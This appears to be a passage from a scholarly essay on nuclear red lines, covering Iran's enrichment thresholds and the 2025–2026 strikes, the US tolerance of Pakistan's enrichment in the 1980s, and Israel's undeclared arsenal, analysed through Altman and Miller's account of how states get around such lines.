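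Singh proposed more red lines because Iran could evade a single limit on its stock of 20 per cent uranium. It could enrich small batches to a higher level. It could also perfect faster centrifuges, build a secret plant, or obstruct inspectors in steps that would look too modest to justify an international response. He wanted red lines covering the enrichment level, the stock, centrifuges, inspectors' access and covert sites. These would close most of the gaps but lose much of the appeal of a single line, which can serve as a focal point in a way that a list of five hardly can. They would also give leaders several possible occasions for war, some of them minor, and no obvious reason to choose one over another.

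President Obama preferred a later red line: the United States would not let Iran acquire a nuclear weapon, whereas Netanyahu would not let it acquire the capability to make one. In 2013 the political scientists Hymans and Gratias traced the disagreement to an assumption about testing. They argued that Netanyahu's position treats a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium as practically a bomb, because a state does not technically need to test one. Obama's position assumes that Iran would conduct a test once it was technically and psychologically ready to assemble an arsenal. Hymans and Gratias thought Iran was very unlikely to build an arsenal of untested bombs, so they found Obama's line easier to defend.

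Their case has a weakness even if they were right about the test. Lebovic pointed out that Iran could make a large amount of material, hide it in scattered places, and build several devices before testing one. An attacker that waited for the test would then face more targets than before, and some of them would already be bombs. North Korea was in a similar position in 2006.

Israel also lacked the heavy bunker-busting bombs and refuelling aircraft of the United States, so the Iranian program would move out of Israel's reach earlier. Lebovic argued that this explains why Israel drew its red lines earlier. Such a line marks the last moment at which a particular attacker could succeed, so it moves whenever Iran digs a deeper tunnel or the attacker buys a better bomb. The attacker's own planners are best placed to say where it is, and Iran had no reliable way of knowing.

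### The one-year standard and the climb to 60 per cent

The nuclear deal of July 2015 replaced these competing lines with agreed ones. According to Lebovic, Iran would run about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges at a single plant, Natanz, for ten years. For fifteen years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, the level used in power-reactor fuel, and not enrich at all at Fordow, its plant inside a mountain. It would also cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from 10,000 kg to 300 kg and accept far-reaching inspections.

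American negotiators had chosen these limits to raise the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The table shows roughly how this worked. Iran's remaining centrifuges could do about 4,500 SWU a year, so breakout would take fourteen months starting from natural uranium, or about a year using the permitted stock. The negotiators chose twelve months because it was a round figure that would leave time to detect a breach and respond to it, not because anything physical happens at that point. The agreement made it a constructed focal point, and for a time all sides treated it as one.

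The first penalty for breaching the deal was the return of sanctions, not an attack. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019. Iran resumed enrichment to 20 per cent in January 2021 and reached 60 per cent for the first time that April, but no state attacked in response. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that Iran is the only state without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced and accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

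By December 2021 Iran's breakout time was probably as short as a month, according to Brewer and Miller (2021) in *A Redline for Iran?*. Every president since George W. Bush had said that all options were on the table, they wrote, but for most of that time none had needed to decide what would trigger an attack, because Iran was many months or years from having the material for a bomb. They urged the Biden administration to decide which advances were truly unacceptable, and to do so before Iran started building a weapon. Iran might still need a year or two to make one that fitted on a missile, but inspectors did not monitor that work, and it would be much harder to detect and stop than enrichment.

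Iran continued to add to its stock of enriched uranium, which Noronha puts at 142.1 kg at 60 per cent and 751.3 kg at 20 per cent in May 2024. The 20 per cent uranium alone was enough for about five bombs, several times the limit Netanyahu set in 2012. In July 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken put the breakout time at one or two weeks. According to Noronha, Western governments would protest if Iran kept accumulating uranium at enrichment levels it had already reached, but Iran would risk an attack if it began enriching to 90 per cent.

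Iran did not cross the 90 per cent line, as far as anyone has shown publicly, but the line was a poor measure of the danger. By the time uranium reaches 60 per cent, 98 per cent of the enrichment work is done, and Noronha thought such material might already be usable in a crude device. Iran could therefore respect the limit while steadily shortening the one remaining step. Lebovic had warned that a precise line shows a state how far it can safely go, and Miller, with Dan Altman, had developed a broader theory of red lines and their weaknesses. Noronha advised announcing a line that was firm "but not overly precise". This would leave Iran less room to exploit the wording, but it would also make it harder for allies, or Iran, to recognise when the line had been crossed.

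### The reasons given in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations, mainly by failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June. Israel attacked Iran early that morning.

Netanyahu (2025), announcing the campaign in *Operation Rising Lion*, said Iran had produced enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs in "recent years". He said that in "recent months" it had taken new steps to turn the uranium into a weapon, and could have one within a year or perhaps a few months. He also cited its plans to build thousands of ballistic missiles. Four days later Danon (2025), in *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, sent the Security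 Council a letter from Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar. Sa'ar attributed the attack to "a critical development" in Iran's covert weapons program and to the threat of imminent Iranian attacks, and called it the "last window of opportunity". He mentioned highly enriched uranium as background and gave no details of the critical development.

The United States joined the attack on 22 June, bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the United Nations (2025) told the Security Council that the aim was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. Its letter came closer than Israel's to naming an enrichment line, complaining that Iran would not stop enriching beyond "the threshold needed for peaceful, civilian power generation". But Iran had first passed that threshold in 2010, when it began enriching to 20 per cent, and by June 2025 it had been continuously above it for more than four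 years. President Trump's own demand, which Netanyahu quoted with approval, was for no enrichment at all, a line that Iran had crossed about two decades earlier. Iran had crossed both lines too long ago for either to explain why the attack came that week.

The date did fit a deadline set by Trump, who had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and remarked on 13 June that it was day 61. But the deadline was an artificial threshold, since it corresponded to nothing in Iran's program, and there are other explanations for the timing. In August 2024 Noronha had argued that Iran would struggle to inflict serious harm in response to an attack if Israel first crippled Hezbollah, its ally in Lebanon. Israel did this that autumn, and Netanyahu boasted of it when he announced the attack. The expected harm from retaliation had therefore fallen sharply in the year before the war, while Iran's enrichment had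 continued much as before. Burdette and Demelash include the cost of preventive action among their four variables, and here it seems to explain the timing better than any enrichment level.

American intelligence agencies disagreed with Israel about what Iran was building. In March 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that they still judged that Iran was not making a nuclear weapon, and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restored the weapons program he suspended in 2003. She added that Iran's uranium stock was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. The Israeli claim might still have been true, since scientists can do preparatory work without an order to build a bomb. In June 2024 American and Israeli officials had already spoken of computer modelling that would be useful for building one. The dispute was about the scientists' work,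 the part of the program that outsiders could see least. Netanyahu and Sa'ar based their case for urgency on secret intelligence about that work, and used the uranium that inspectors had weighed as background.

This weakens the second premise of the threshold argument, that nuclear programs supplied clear occasions for war. Iran passed most of several visible thresholds without being attacked. Israel then justified a war by citing an advance that the public could not see and that the intelligence agencies of its closest ally, the United States, had not confirmed.

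### The reasons given in February 2026

On 24 June 2025, Netanyahu (2025) said in *Historic Victory Achieved in 12 Days of Operation Rising Lion* that Israel had removed the threat of nuclear annihilation. Eight months later, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again.

This time both governments had declared a red line, though a vague one. Ward (2026), reporting for Reuters on the day of the attack, noted that they had repeatedly warned Iran that they would strike again if it pressed ahead with its nuclear and missile programs. In an address that CTV News printed in full, Trump recalled a warning never to resume the pursuit of nuclear weapons and said that Iran had "attempted to rebuild". But he didn't specify an enrichment level, quantity or site that would count as rebuilding, and much of the speech concerned missiles, terrorism and the Iranian navy. His statement that "We're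 doing this not for now. We're doing this for the future" is a fair description of preventive war.

Netanyahu was more exact about timing. In the Associated Press transcript *Read Netanyahu's full statement on Iran attacks* (2026), he said Iran was planning to rebuild its nuclear and missile capabilities deep underground, and that "if we do not stop them now, they will become invulnerable." This is the kind of early red line Lebovic had described, set at the limit of what the attacker can destroy. Iran could cross it by building underground facilities before enriching any more uranium.

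The formal documents are even vaguer about any nuclear trigger. In a report to Congress on 2 March, the White House (2026) said that Iran continued to seek the means to possess nuclear weapons, but the targets it listed were missile sites, naval mining capabilities, air defences and command centres. The campaign did reach nuclear sites, and the IAEA later identified damage to entrance buildings at Natanz. The US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) treats the attack as a new stage of an existing conflict. It accuses Iran of building missiles as a shield behind which it could restore its nuclear program, and of refusing to negotiate in good faith. Israel sent its own letter the same day. Meletis (2026) writes that the two letters cover Iran's steps toward nuclear weapons and the strengthening of its missile arsenal.

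Some officials claimed that a threshold was near. Global News reports that before the war members of the administration said Iran was weeks away from a weapon. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) reports that Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks. The day before, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had said the agency had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that Iranian officials said the country was no longer enriching uranium because of the damage to its plants, though inspectors could not check this.

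Gabbard's testimony on 18 March did not settle whether Iran had crossed the line. In her written testimony, she stated that the strikes of 2025 had "obliterated" the enrichment program and that there had been "no efforts" since to rebuild it. She left this passage out at the hearing, citing lack of time, and said instead that Iran was "trying to recover from the severe damage" to its nuclear infrastructure (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). Al-Monitor (2026) reports that she also told senators that Iran still intended to rebuild enrichment. These statements may be consistent if Iran was clearing rubble and making plans but not installing centrifuges. Whether that counts as rebuilding depends on how the term is defined, and neither government had announced a definition.

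A senator asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies thought the nuclear threat was imminent. According to Hall and Schneid, Gabbard replied that only the president could determine whether a threat was imminent. On this view, the president decides where the threshold for war lies. One of Gabbard's senior deputies, Joe Kent, had resigned the day before because he believed Iran posed no imminent threat. By then the war had killed Khamenei, closed the Strait of Hormuz to much of its oil traffic and damaged data centres.

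### Counting uranium and judging motives

Lebovic had argued ten years earlier that debates about where to draw the line were mostly disguised arguments about what Iran wanted. He took the idea from the Cold War, when American hawks and doves quarrelled for decades over the size of Soviet missiles and loopholes in treaties. Neither side could settle the matter with numbers, because they disagreed about Soviet goals and how much risk Soviet leaders would accept. When Moscow agreed to intrusive inspections in 1987, many hawks changed their minds about its goals and then stopped worrying about missile counts, although the Soviet nuclear force had hardly changed.

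Lebovic applied the same reasoning to nuclear programs. Japan and South Korea had more developed nuclear industries than Iran, and by several measures could build a bomb more easily, but nobody proposed red lines for them. People wanted early red lines for Iran if they thought it would use a bomb to attack or coerce its neighbours, and late or vague ones if they thought it had little use for a bomb. In Lebovic's view, technical indicators drew attention away from these assumptions about what Iran would do with a bomb, which determined where people wanted the lines.

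The official statements of 2025 and 2026 fit this account well. The American letters devote far more space to embassy seizures, bombings and threats than to centrifuges, and the June 2025 letter concludes from this record that there is "no basis to believe" Iran's claims of peaceful intent. When the two governments attacked in 2026, Iran's enrichment capacity was much smaller than it had been a year earlier. The attack makes sense only if they cared more about Iran's presumed aims and its ability to recover than about its current output.

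The letters are imperfect evidence of motive, though. The United States and Israel wrote them to claim self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to armed attacks, so their lawyers had good reason to stress past violence and imminent danger even if leaders were more worried about enrichment. Netanyahu did not have to make that legal case in his speeches, and in June 2025 he began with the uranium. His warning would have been much less alarming if Iran had held only reactor fuel. A large stock at 60 per cent meant that any work on a weapon could matter within months, so enrichment made such work more threatening even though it did not determine when the attacks took place.

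Intentions are also harder to observe than uranium, so governments have to infer them. One of the better clues to Iran's was a uranium stockpile far larger than its reactors could use. Lebovic himself warned against reading too much into a state's refusal to cooperate. In 2002 American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, partly because they already believed it was hiding weapons. A government that gave up measurable red lines and acted on its view of a rival's character would be more likely to repeat that mistake.

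Singh, like Brewer and Miller, is therefore right that governments should decide beforehand which advances they could not accept. Such limits constrain the attacker as well as the target, since a leader who has named a measurable limit has to explain an attack that comes before anyone crosses it. But they are better suited to bargaining and warning than to predicting war. An observer in 2021 who knew every declared enrichment limit would have expected a crisis when Iran reached 60 per cent, but would have had no particular reason to expect an attack in June 2025 or February 2026.

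### What inspectors can see now

The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked in June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9 kg. Iran also had 184.1 kg at 20 per cent and about 6,000 kg at up to 5 per cent. At 42 kg per bomb, the 60 per cent stock would be enough for ten bombs. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* gives the same number, using an IAEA yardstick. The agency and Western governments believe that most of this material survived the bombing, and Washington wants Iran to give it up.

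Nobody outside Iran can confirm how much enriched uranium it has or where it is. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors in June 2025. An agreement that September to let them return lapsed within weeks, and Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal inspections would be inconsistent with its security. Years earlier, Lebovic had recorded the objection that attacking a country gives it less reason to admit inspectors, because what they find could help an enemy choose the next targets. The agency has had to rely on commercial satellite pictures, which early in 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium. On 27 February, the day before the second attack began, the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* described the agency's latest report, in which it said it still could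 not verify the stock.

Outsiders could tell whether Iran had crossed the red lines on enrichment largely because Iran let inspectors in to measure. A nuclear test can be detected from its dust and shock waves, but a cylinder of uranium gas in a tunnel produces neither. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reports that Grossi told the agency's board in September 2026 that it had been unable to verify the program for more than a year. In June that year, his inspectors were able to visit the power station at Bushehr, but none of the enrichment plants.

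The IAEA is most worried about the new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing started. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November in which the agency admitted that it did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Iran has said that the plant was attacked but has not shown anyone the damage. Enriching uranium from 60 per cent to weapons grade takes only about a fortieth of the work needed to get there from natural uranium, so a small plant could do it. If Iran began enriching to 90 per cent at Isfahan, it would cross the last line that most Western analysts had thought would lead to war, and the IAEA would have no inspectors there to notice.

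## Pakistan and Israel: nuclear weapons without a declared test

In the 1980s the United States set Pakistan a precise limit on uranium enrichment, learned from its own intelligence that Pakistan had broken it, and kept sending aid. By then Israel had possessed nuclear weapons for more than a decade without announcing them, under an arrangement with Washington that depended on what it meant to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the region. Pakistan did not test a bomb until 1998, long after it could build one, and Israel has never acknowledged a test.

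### A limit of 5 per cent

The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred American aid to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that began enriching uranium for weapons. President Carter suspended aid to Pakistan under it in 1979, after the discovery of a centrifuge plant at Kahuta. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Within weeks Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington would set the nuclear issue aside for the time being.

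The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes the bargain that followed under President Reagan. Congress exempted Pakistan from the Symington Amendment for several years, on condition that aid would stop if Pakistan tested a bomb. The United States sold Pakistan F-16 fighters, and Pakistan passed American aid to the Afghan resistance. In December 1982 Reagan told Pakistan's military ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that Pakistan was not to assemble or test a nuclear device, transfer the technology for one, violate international safeguards, or separate plutonium outside them. He did not mention enrichment, although the enrichment plant at Kahuta was the one most likely to give Pakistan a bomb.

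By the summer of 1984 American officials saw a "stark choice" between accepting Pakistan's nuclear work and ending the security relationship, and thought either would be a serious defeat. An enrichment limit seemed to offer a way out. Zia had recently told the American ambassador, Deane Hinton, that Pakistan would not enrich uranium above 5 per cent, a level suited to reactor fuel, and American officials wanted this assurance in writing.

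*The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr 2015) documents the disagreement among US officials over what to threaten. The Pentagon wanted to warn Zia only that crossing the line would have "the gravest impact". Kenneth Adelman, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted Reagan to say that aid would end. He argued that vaguer language might lead Zia to expect American aid even while he stockpiled bombs, although Congress would cut it off.

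Reagan wrote to Zia on 12 September that enrichment above 5 per cent "would have the same significance" as the acts he had warned against in 1982, and the same implications for the security relationship, but he did not say that aid would stop. In his reply on 7 November, Zia denied any intention of making a bomb and promised to do nothing to embarrass Reagan's administration, but he did not mention the 5 per cent limit. Four months later the administration told Congress that it would supply Pakistan with 500 Sidewinder missiles.

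American officials had strong evidence that Pakistan exceeded the 5 per cent limit within two years. In June 1986 Adelman reported to the White House that Pakistan had been enriching uranium above that level and had reached levels high enough for "one or more nuclear devices". He wrote that Zia "has lied to us again". A month later Pakistan's prime minister, Mohammad Khan Junejo, visited Washington and publicly reaffirmed the limit. In August 1987 Under Secretary of State Michael Armacost told Zia that Kahuta had enriched uranium above 90 per cent. According to the record Burr published, Zia laughed this off and said that the American government "will have to accept my word".

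### Certifying that Pakistan did not possess a bomb

Congress had meanwhile drawn a different line. In 1985 Senator John Glenn and others wanted aid to depend on the president certifying that Pakistan neither possessed nor was developing a nuclear weapon. Reagan could hardly have signed such a certification. The White House and its supporters won a weaker version, named after Senator Larry Pressler. According to an extract from Pressler's memoir published by Penguin India, it required the president to certify every year that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of Pakistan possessing one.

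Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* argues that the amendment actually favoured continued aid. It required the president to find that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device and to judge that aid would help, which a president who wanted to send aid could always do. The finding about possession was also open to interpretation, because a country can keep the core of a bomb in one building and the explosives in another. In a July 1986 briefing book, the State Department estimated that Kahuta, at full capacity, could make enough material for several devices a year, but assessed that Pakistan did not possess one. The amendment did not make aid depend on the 5 per cent limit that Pakistan had promised Reagan it would observe, so Pakistan could exceed that limit and still meet the amendment's conditions.

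In the autumn of 1986 Reagan certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. In July 1987 customs agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani who had tried to buy beryllium and a special steel for centrifuges. On 17 December a jury convicted him of conspiracy and other charges, and on the same day Reagan again told Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear device.

Pervez's conviction also triggered the Solarz Amendment, which required an end to aid when a recipient tried to smuggle nuclear goods out of the United States. In January 1988 Reagan invoked the amendment and immediately waived it on grounds of national security. Congressman James Leach had predicted this six months earlier, when he complained that the amendment put the administration "so much on the spot" that a waiver was "virtually inevitable". His complaint suggests that even a clear threshold may not make a government act if it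 does not want to, because an undeniable breach may only force it to find an excuse.

In November 1988, Reagan certified Pakistan again in *Memorandum on Determination Pursuant to Section 620E(e) of the Foreign Assistance Act* (Reagan, 1988). Bush used the same words in a memorandum with the same title in October 1989 (Bush, 1989). Officials later admitted to interviewers that they knew in 1989 that Pakistan had probably crossed some of the earlier red lines.

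In 1990 President George H. W. Bush did not certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and the United States withheld 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered (Pressler 1995). The United States needed Pakistan less after Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, which may explain the decision. Pakistan's weapons programme may also have advanced, since it reportedly shaped uranium metal into bomb cores during a crisis with India in the spring of 1990. Under either explanation, the 5 per cent limit on enrichment played no part in the decision.

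### Why Washington looked away

The war in Afghanistan was the main reason. In September 1985 the CIA warned that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce his support for the Afghan resistance and work harder on the bomb, and might fall from power. Many officials also believed, or said they believed, that Pakistan would feel less need for nuclear weapons if it had good conventional ones and reliable American support. Adelman disagreed, arguing that Zia valued the aid so much that he might give up enrichment to keep it, but that nobody had made him choose.

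Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb* gives some support to Adelman. According to a review by Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), Miller finds that American sanctions can stop a nuclear program if the threat is credible and the target depends heavily on the United States. He thinks a law that limits the president's discretion can make the threat credible. Pakistan depended on American weapons, but Zia had seen Washington waive one such law after another. It is impossible to know whether real pressure would have worked, because Reagan never applied it.

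Zia's repeated promise not to "embarrass" Reagan probably describes the working limit better than any enrichment percentage. U.S. officials could tolerate what they knew about Kahuta as long as nobody forced them to act on it. In 1987 Richard Murphy, the State Department's senior official for the region, wrote that Zia had approached "a threshold which he cannot cross" without blatantly breaking that promise. Murphy was worried about publicity as well as uranium, because A. Q. Khan, the father of Pakistan's centrifuge program, had recently boasted of a weapons capability and Congress was following the press coverage.

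India had much more reason to attack than the United States did. In August 1984 the CIA's warning officer called an Indian strike "a near-term possibility" and expected it to lead to Pakistani attacks on Indian nuclear plants and then probably to full-scale war. Reagan's officials took this seriously enough to draft talking points offering to help deter India if Pakistan accepted safeguards. India did not attack. State Department analysts had already said in 1981 and 1984 that India might hold back because Pakistan defended its plants well, China might become involved, and an attack might spread radioactive material, but they did not cite the lack of a recognisable trigger as a reason.

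Pakistan finally tested on 28 and 30 May 1998, a little over two weeks after India's tests. According to The Express Tribune's *Pakistan assured US it wouldn't acquire nuclear bomb, reveal CIA documents*, Pakistan then declared itself a nuclear weapon state. The United States imposed sanctions on both countries over the tests, but by the end of 1999, the Congressional Research Service (1999) reported, Congress had allowed the president to waive most of them. The waivers would lapse if either country tested again, so Washington had in effect forgiven the 1998 tests and moved its red line to any further test.

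### What it means to "introduce" a nuclear weapon

Israel secretly began building its nuclear site at Dimona in 1958, and the United States identified it at the end of 1960. From the mid-1960s Israel repeatedly promised that it would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) finds that Israel was on the verge of a bomb by late 1966, chose not to test, and had a device by 1967. Later Israeli accounts describe engineers hurriedly assembling two or three crude devices just before the war of June 1967. Officers also planned to set one off in the Sinai desert as a warning if the war went badly, but Israel won in six days.

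In February 1966 President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt threatened a preventive war if Israel made atomic weapons. Israel crossed that red line little more than a year later without giving him anything he could point to. This is perhaps the best historical support for the idea that the lack of a public event can keep the peace, but it is limited because Nasser already suspected what the Dimona reactor was for, and after its defeat in June 1967 Egypt was in no condition to attack it.

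The US government did not know much more than the Egyptian government. According to the National Security Archive's *The Battle over the NPT*, some people in the CIA had believed since 1966 that Israel had a full weapons capability. In January 1968, the State Department's official view was still that Israel had not started a program to produce a bomb.

Israel wanted to buy 50 American Phantom jets, and Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, saw the sale as a chance to get firmer promises. He wanted Israel to accept inspections twice a year, sign the NPT, and acquire no nuclear weapons or strategic missiles without American knowledge or consent. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, refused. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from one of their November 1968 meetings, Rabin protested that he had not come to "mortgage the sovereignty of the State of Israel".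 He offered to repeat the promise not to introduce nuclear weapons.

The two men then argued over what the promise meant. Rabin said that in his personal view, a country introduced a nuclear weapon when it tested one or publicly acknowledged having one. Warnke thought that having all the physical parts was enough. He told Cohen years later that Rabin's definition had convinced him Israel already had the bomb. A country without a bomb would have had little reason to insist that an untested and unannounced one did not count.

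President Johnson had told Warnke not to press the point, and the sale went ahead with it unsettled. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* reproduces Warnke's final letter, in which he wrote that "physical possession and control" of nuclear arms would constitute introducing them, and that a breach would be grounds for cancelling the contract. Israel reserved its own interpretation. The two governments had thus accepted the same red line but placed it at different points in the program. Parties to a commercial contract that defines AGI could similarly disagree about when the definition has been met.

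When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, Warnke and other Pentagon officials urged the new administration to try again. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard wrote that a failure to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it. Packard and his counterpart at the State Department, Elliot Richardson, met Rabin on 29 July. The State Department's *Israel's Nuclear Program* (1969) shows that Richardson asked for an assurance that Israel's promise not to introduce nuclear weapons meant that it would not possess them. But Nixon had already decided against threatening to withhold the Phantoms, so Richardson could only express concern, and Rabin gave him no answer that day.

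In a memorandum of 19 July quoted by Ynetnews, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that Israel plainly interpreted its pledge as allowing it to possess nuclear weapons under certain conditions. In a draft from about the same time, he wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". State Department officials warned that an acknowledged Israeli bomb could encourage Arab countries to seek their own, increase the danger of a clash between the superpowers, and lead much of the world to blame the United States.

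By September the intelligence agencies were advising that Israel "might very well now have a nuclear bomb", so a red line drawn at possession was probably useless by then. On 26 September Nixon met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, alone in the Oval Office. No record of what they agreed has surfaced in either country. Cohen and Burr infer that Meir admitted, directly or by implication, that Israel had a weapons capability. Burr concludes from Nixon's conduct that he was willing to tolerate the weapons as long as they stayed secret. Washington soon stopped pressing Israel to sign the NPT, and the American visits to Dimona ended.

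Washington and Israel had settled on Rabin's line. Everyone would know at once if Israel announced a bomb, whereas nobody could count the parts whose possession would have crossed Warnke's line. In Schelling's terms, this made Rabin's line a much better focal point. It could do almost nothing to stop Israel from arming, but by then the two governments were no longer using it for that.

### The flash of September 1979

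A nuclear test would have crossed even Rabin's line. On 22 September 1979 an ageing American satellite, Vela 6911, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash somewhere between southern Africa and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a very short, bright flash. The shock wave then heats the surrounding air until it becomes opaque and hides the fireball. As the air cools and clears, a second, longer flash appears. Few natural events produce this pattern, and Vela satellites had recorded it dozens of times before, always from real explosions.

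Aircraft searched for radioactive debris, as they had in 1949, but found none. Carter's science adviser asked a panel of scientists, chaired by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine the evidence. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The readings of the second flash from the satellite's two light sensors differed in a way not seen in earlier tests. The panel thought a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and knocked off fragments that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

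Other government scientists disagreed. The Naval Research Laboratory studied underwater sounds from the same morning and traced them to an explosion near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. The Defense Intelligence Agency also thought a nuclear test was the more likely explanation. In February 1980, three months before the panel reported, Carter wrote in his diary that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had exploded a bomb at sea. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright re-examined the sound data and measurements of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, and found that they supported the case for a nuclear explosion. Many specialists now think Israel tested a weapon, perhaps with South African help, though neither country has admitted it.

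A confirmed Israeli test would have put Carter in a very difficult position. He had brokered peace between Egypt and Israel that March, and under American law, countries that tested risked losing aid. The government therefore had no reason to resolve the doubt. The Soviet test of 1949 had been much easier to establish, partly because every agency in Washington wanted to know the answer. This does not show that Ruina's panel distorted its findings, since the mismatch between the sensors was real and the missing debris was a serious gap in the evidence.

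### Four ways around a red line

In 2017 the political scientists Dan Altman and Nicholas Miller gave a general account of how states get past lines like these. They built on Schelling's observation that when a state threatens to punish a certain act, its rival can infer that anything short of that act will go unpunished. A state that wants a bomb can therefore look for where the line is weakest and advance there without plainly defying the threat. Altman and Miller distinguished four weaknesses.

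A line drawn at a point on a scale is usually arbitrary, so a rival can go slightly over it and the punishment will seem out of proportion to the offence. The 5 per cent limit was arbitrary in this way. In November 1984, ten weeks after Reagan's letter, his deputy national security adviser, John Poindexter, and members of the National Security Council staff were giving the figure as 3 per cent.

When a red line is imprecise, the two sides can disagree about whether a given act crosses it. "Introduce" is the obvious example, and "possess", in the Pressler Amendment, is a less vague one. Altman and Miller distinguish imprecision from failing to state a line openly, because a government can announce a vague line publicly or convey an exact one through a private hint. They also allow that vagueness can be useful when it lets governments set aside one dispute and agree on something else. Warnke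 and Rabin used it this way to agree on the sale of 50 aircraft.

Some red lines are hard to verify. Pakistan allowed no inspectors into Kahuta, so Zia could deny what American intelligence had found, and the United States could not publish its evidence without revealing how it got it. Other red lines are incomplete because they leave open another route to the same end. Reagan's 1982 list covered plutonium but not enriched uranium. A ban on testing still allows an untested arsenal, as American officials knew. When State Department staff prepared for a hearing in 1985, someone noted on a draft that, according to government experts, Pakistan could have "high confidence" in its weapons without a real nuclear test.

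Altman and Miller drew their evidence from many such histories, including those of India, South Africa, Iran and North Korea. India got around a line in 1974 by calling its first test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". But Altman and Miller warn that when a state crosses a line with one of these weaknesses, the weakness may not be the reason. Altman's data on seizures of territory also suggest that advancing by small slices is less common than people think, with only a handful of clear cases since 1918.

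That warning matters for Pakistan. The theory explains well how Zia could deny and delay, but American officials were not really confused. By August 1987 they had a numerical limit and a reading far above it, and a senior diplomat was willing to tell Zia so. A better-designed red line would not have changed the war in Afghanistan or their wish to keep sending aid. The theory fits Israel better, because the disputed verb let both governments avoid a confrontation that some American officials wanted.

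Evidence also suggests that a visible test makes a difference. Miller argues in his book that China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974 transformed American policy because they convinced officials that one new nuclear state would lead to others. Jayita Sarkar, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, observes that Israel's capability never caused such alarm. Coe, another reviewer, thinks Miller exaggerates the change, since Kennedy had begun to resist the spread of nuclear weapons before China tested. Even so, the contrast suggests that an undeclared bomb is easier to ignore than a declared one. The alarm after the Chinese and Indian tests led to treaties, export controls and sanctions, not to war.

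### When does a state have the bomb?

Scholars who study the spread of nuclear weapons need a date on which each country acquired them, and that date is hard to set for Pakistan and Israel. Researchers had traditionally used a country's first nuclear test, but some had switched to the earlier point at which it had enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb. In 2010, Jacques Hymans defended using the test. He pointed out that a country can have the material and still fail to design a weapon that works, so counting material can greatly exaggerate the number of nuclear powers.

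His argument is strong for struggling programs, but it does not fit Israel, which almost everybody regards as a nuclear power although it has never acknowledged a test. Pakistan poses a similar problem for about a decade before its 1998 tests. Two widely used datasets, by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way (2004) and by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke (2007), try to count untested weapons, but they give different years for when states acquired them.

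| Country | Singh and Way | Jo and Gartzke | First acknowledged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 1972 | 1966 | none |
| India | 1974 | 1988 | 1974 |
| Pakistan | 1990 | 1987 | 1998 |

The reasons for the disagreement differ by row. Nobody doubts that India set off a nuclear device in 1974. Singh and Way count that explosion, while Jo and Gartzke count India only from when it was ready to have actual weapons, so the fourteen years between their dates come almost entirely from their definitions. For Israel and Pakistan, the facts are uncertain because both governments hid them. Earlier stages are no easier to date. A later version of Way's list and another by Philipp Bleek differ even on whether Argentina, Australia, Egypt and Taiwan ever pursued a bomb or only explored the idea.

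A foreign minister who had promised war "if Pakistan gets the bomb" would have faced both kinds of uncertainty in 1987, without the decades of declassified papers that the scholars had. International law would not have helped, because the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had manufactured and exploded a device before 1 January 1967. By that definition India, Israel and Pakistan, which together have more than 400 warheads, are not nuclear-weapon states.

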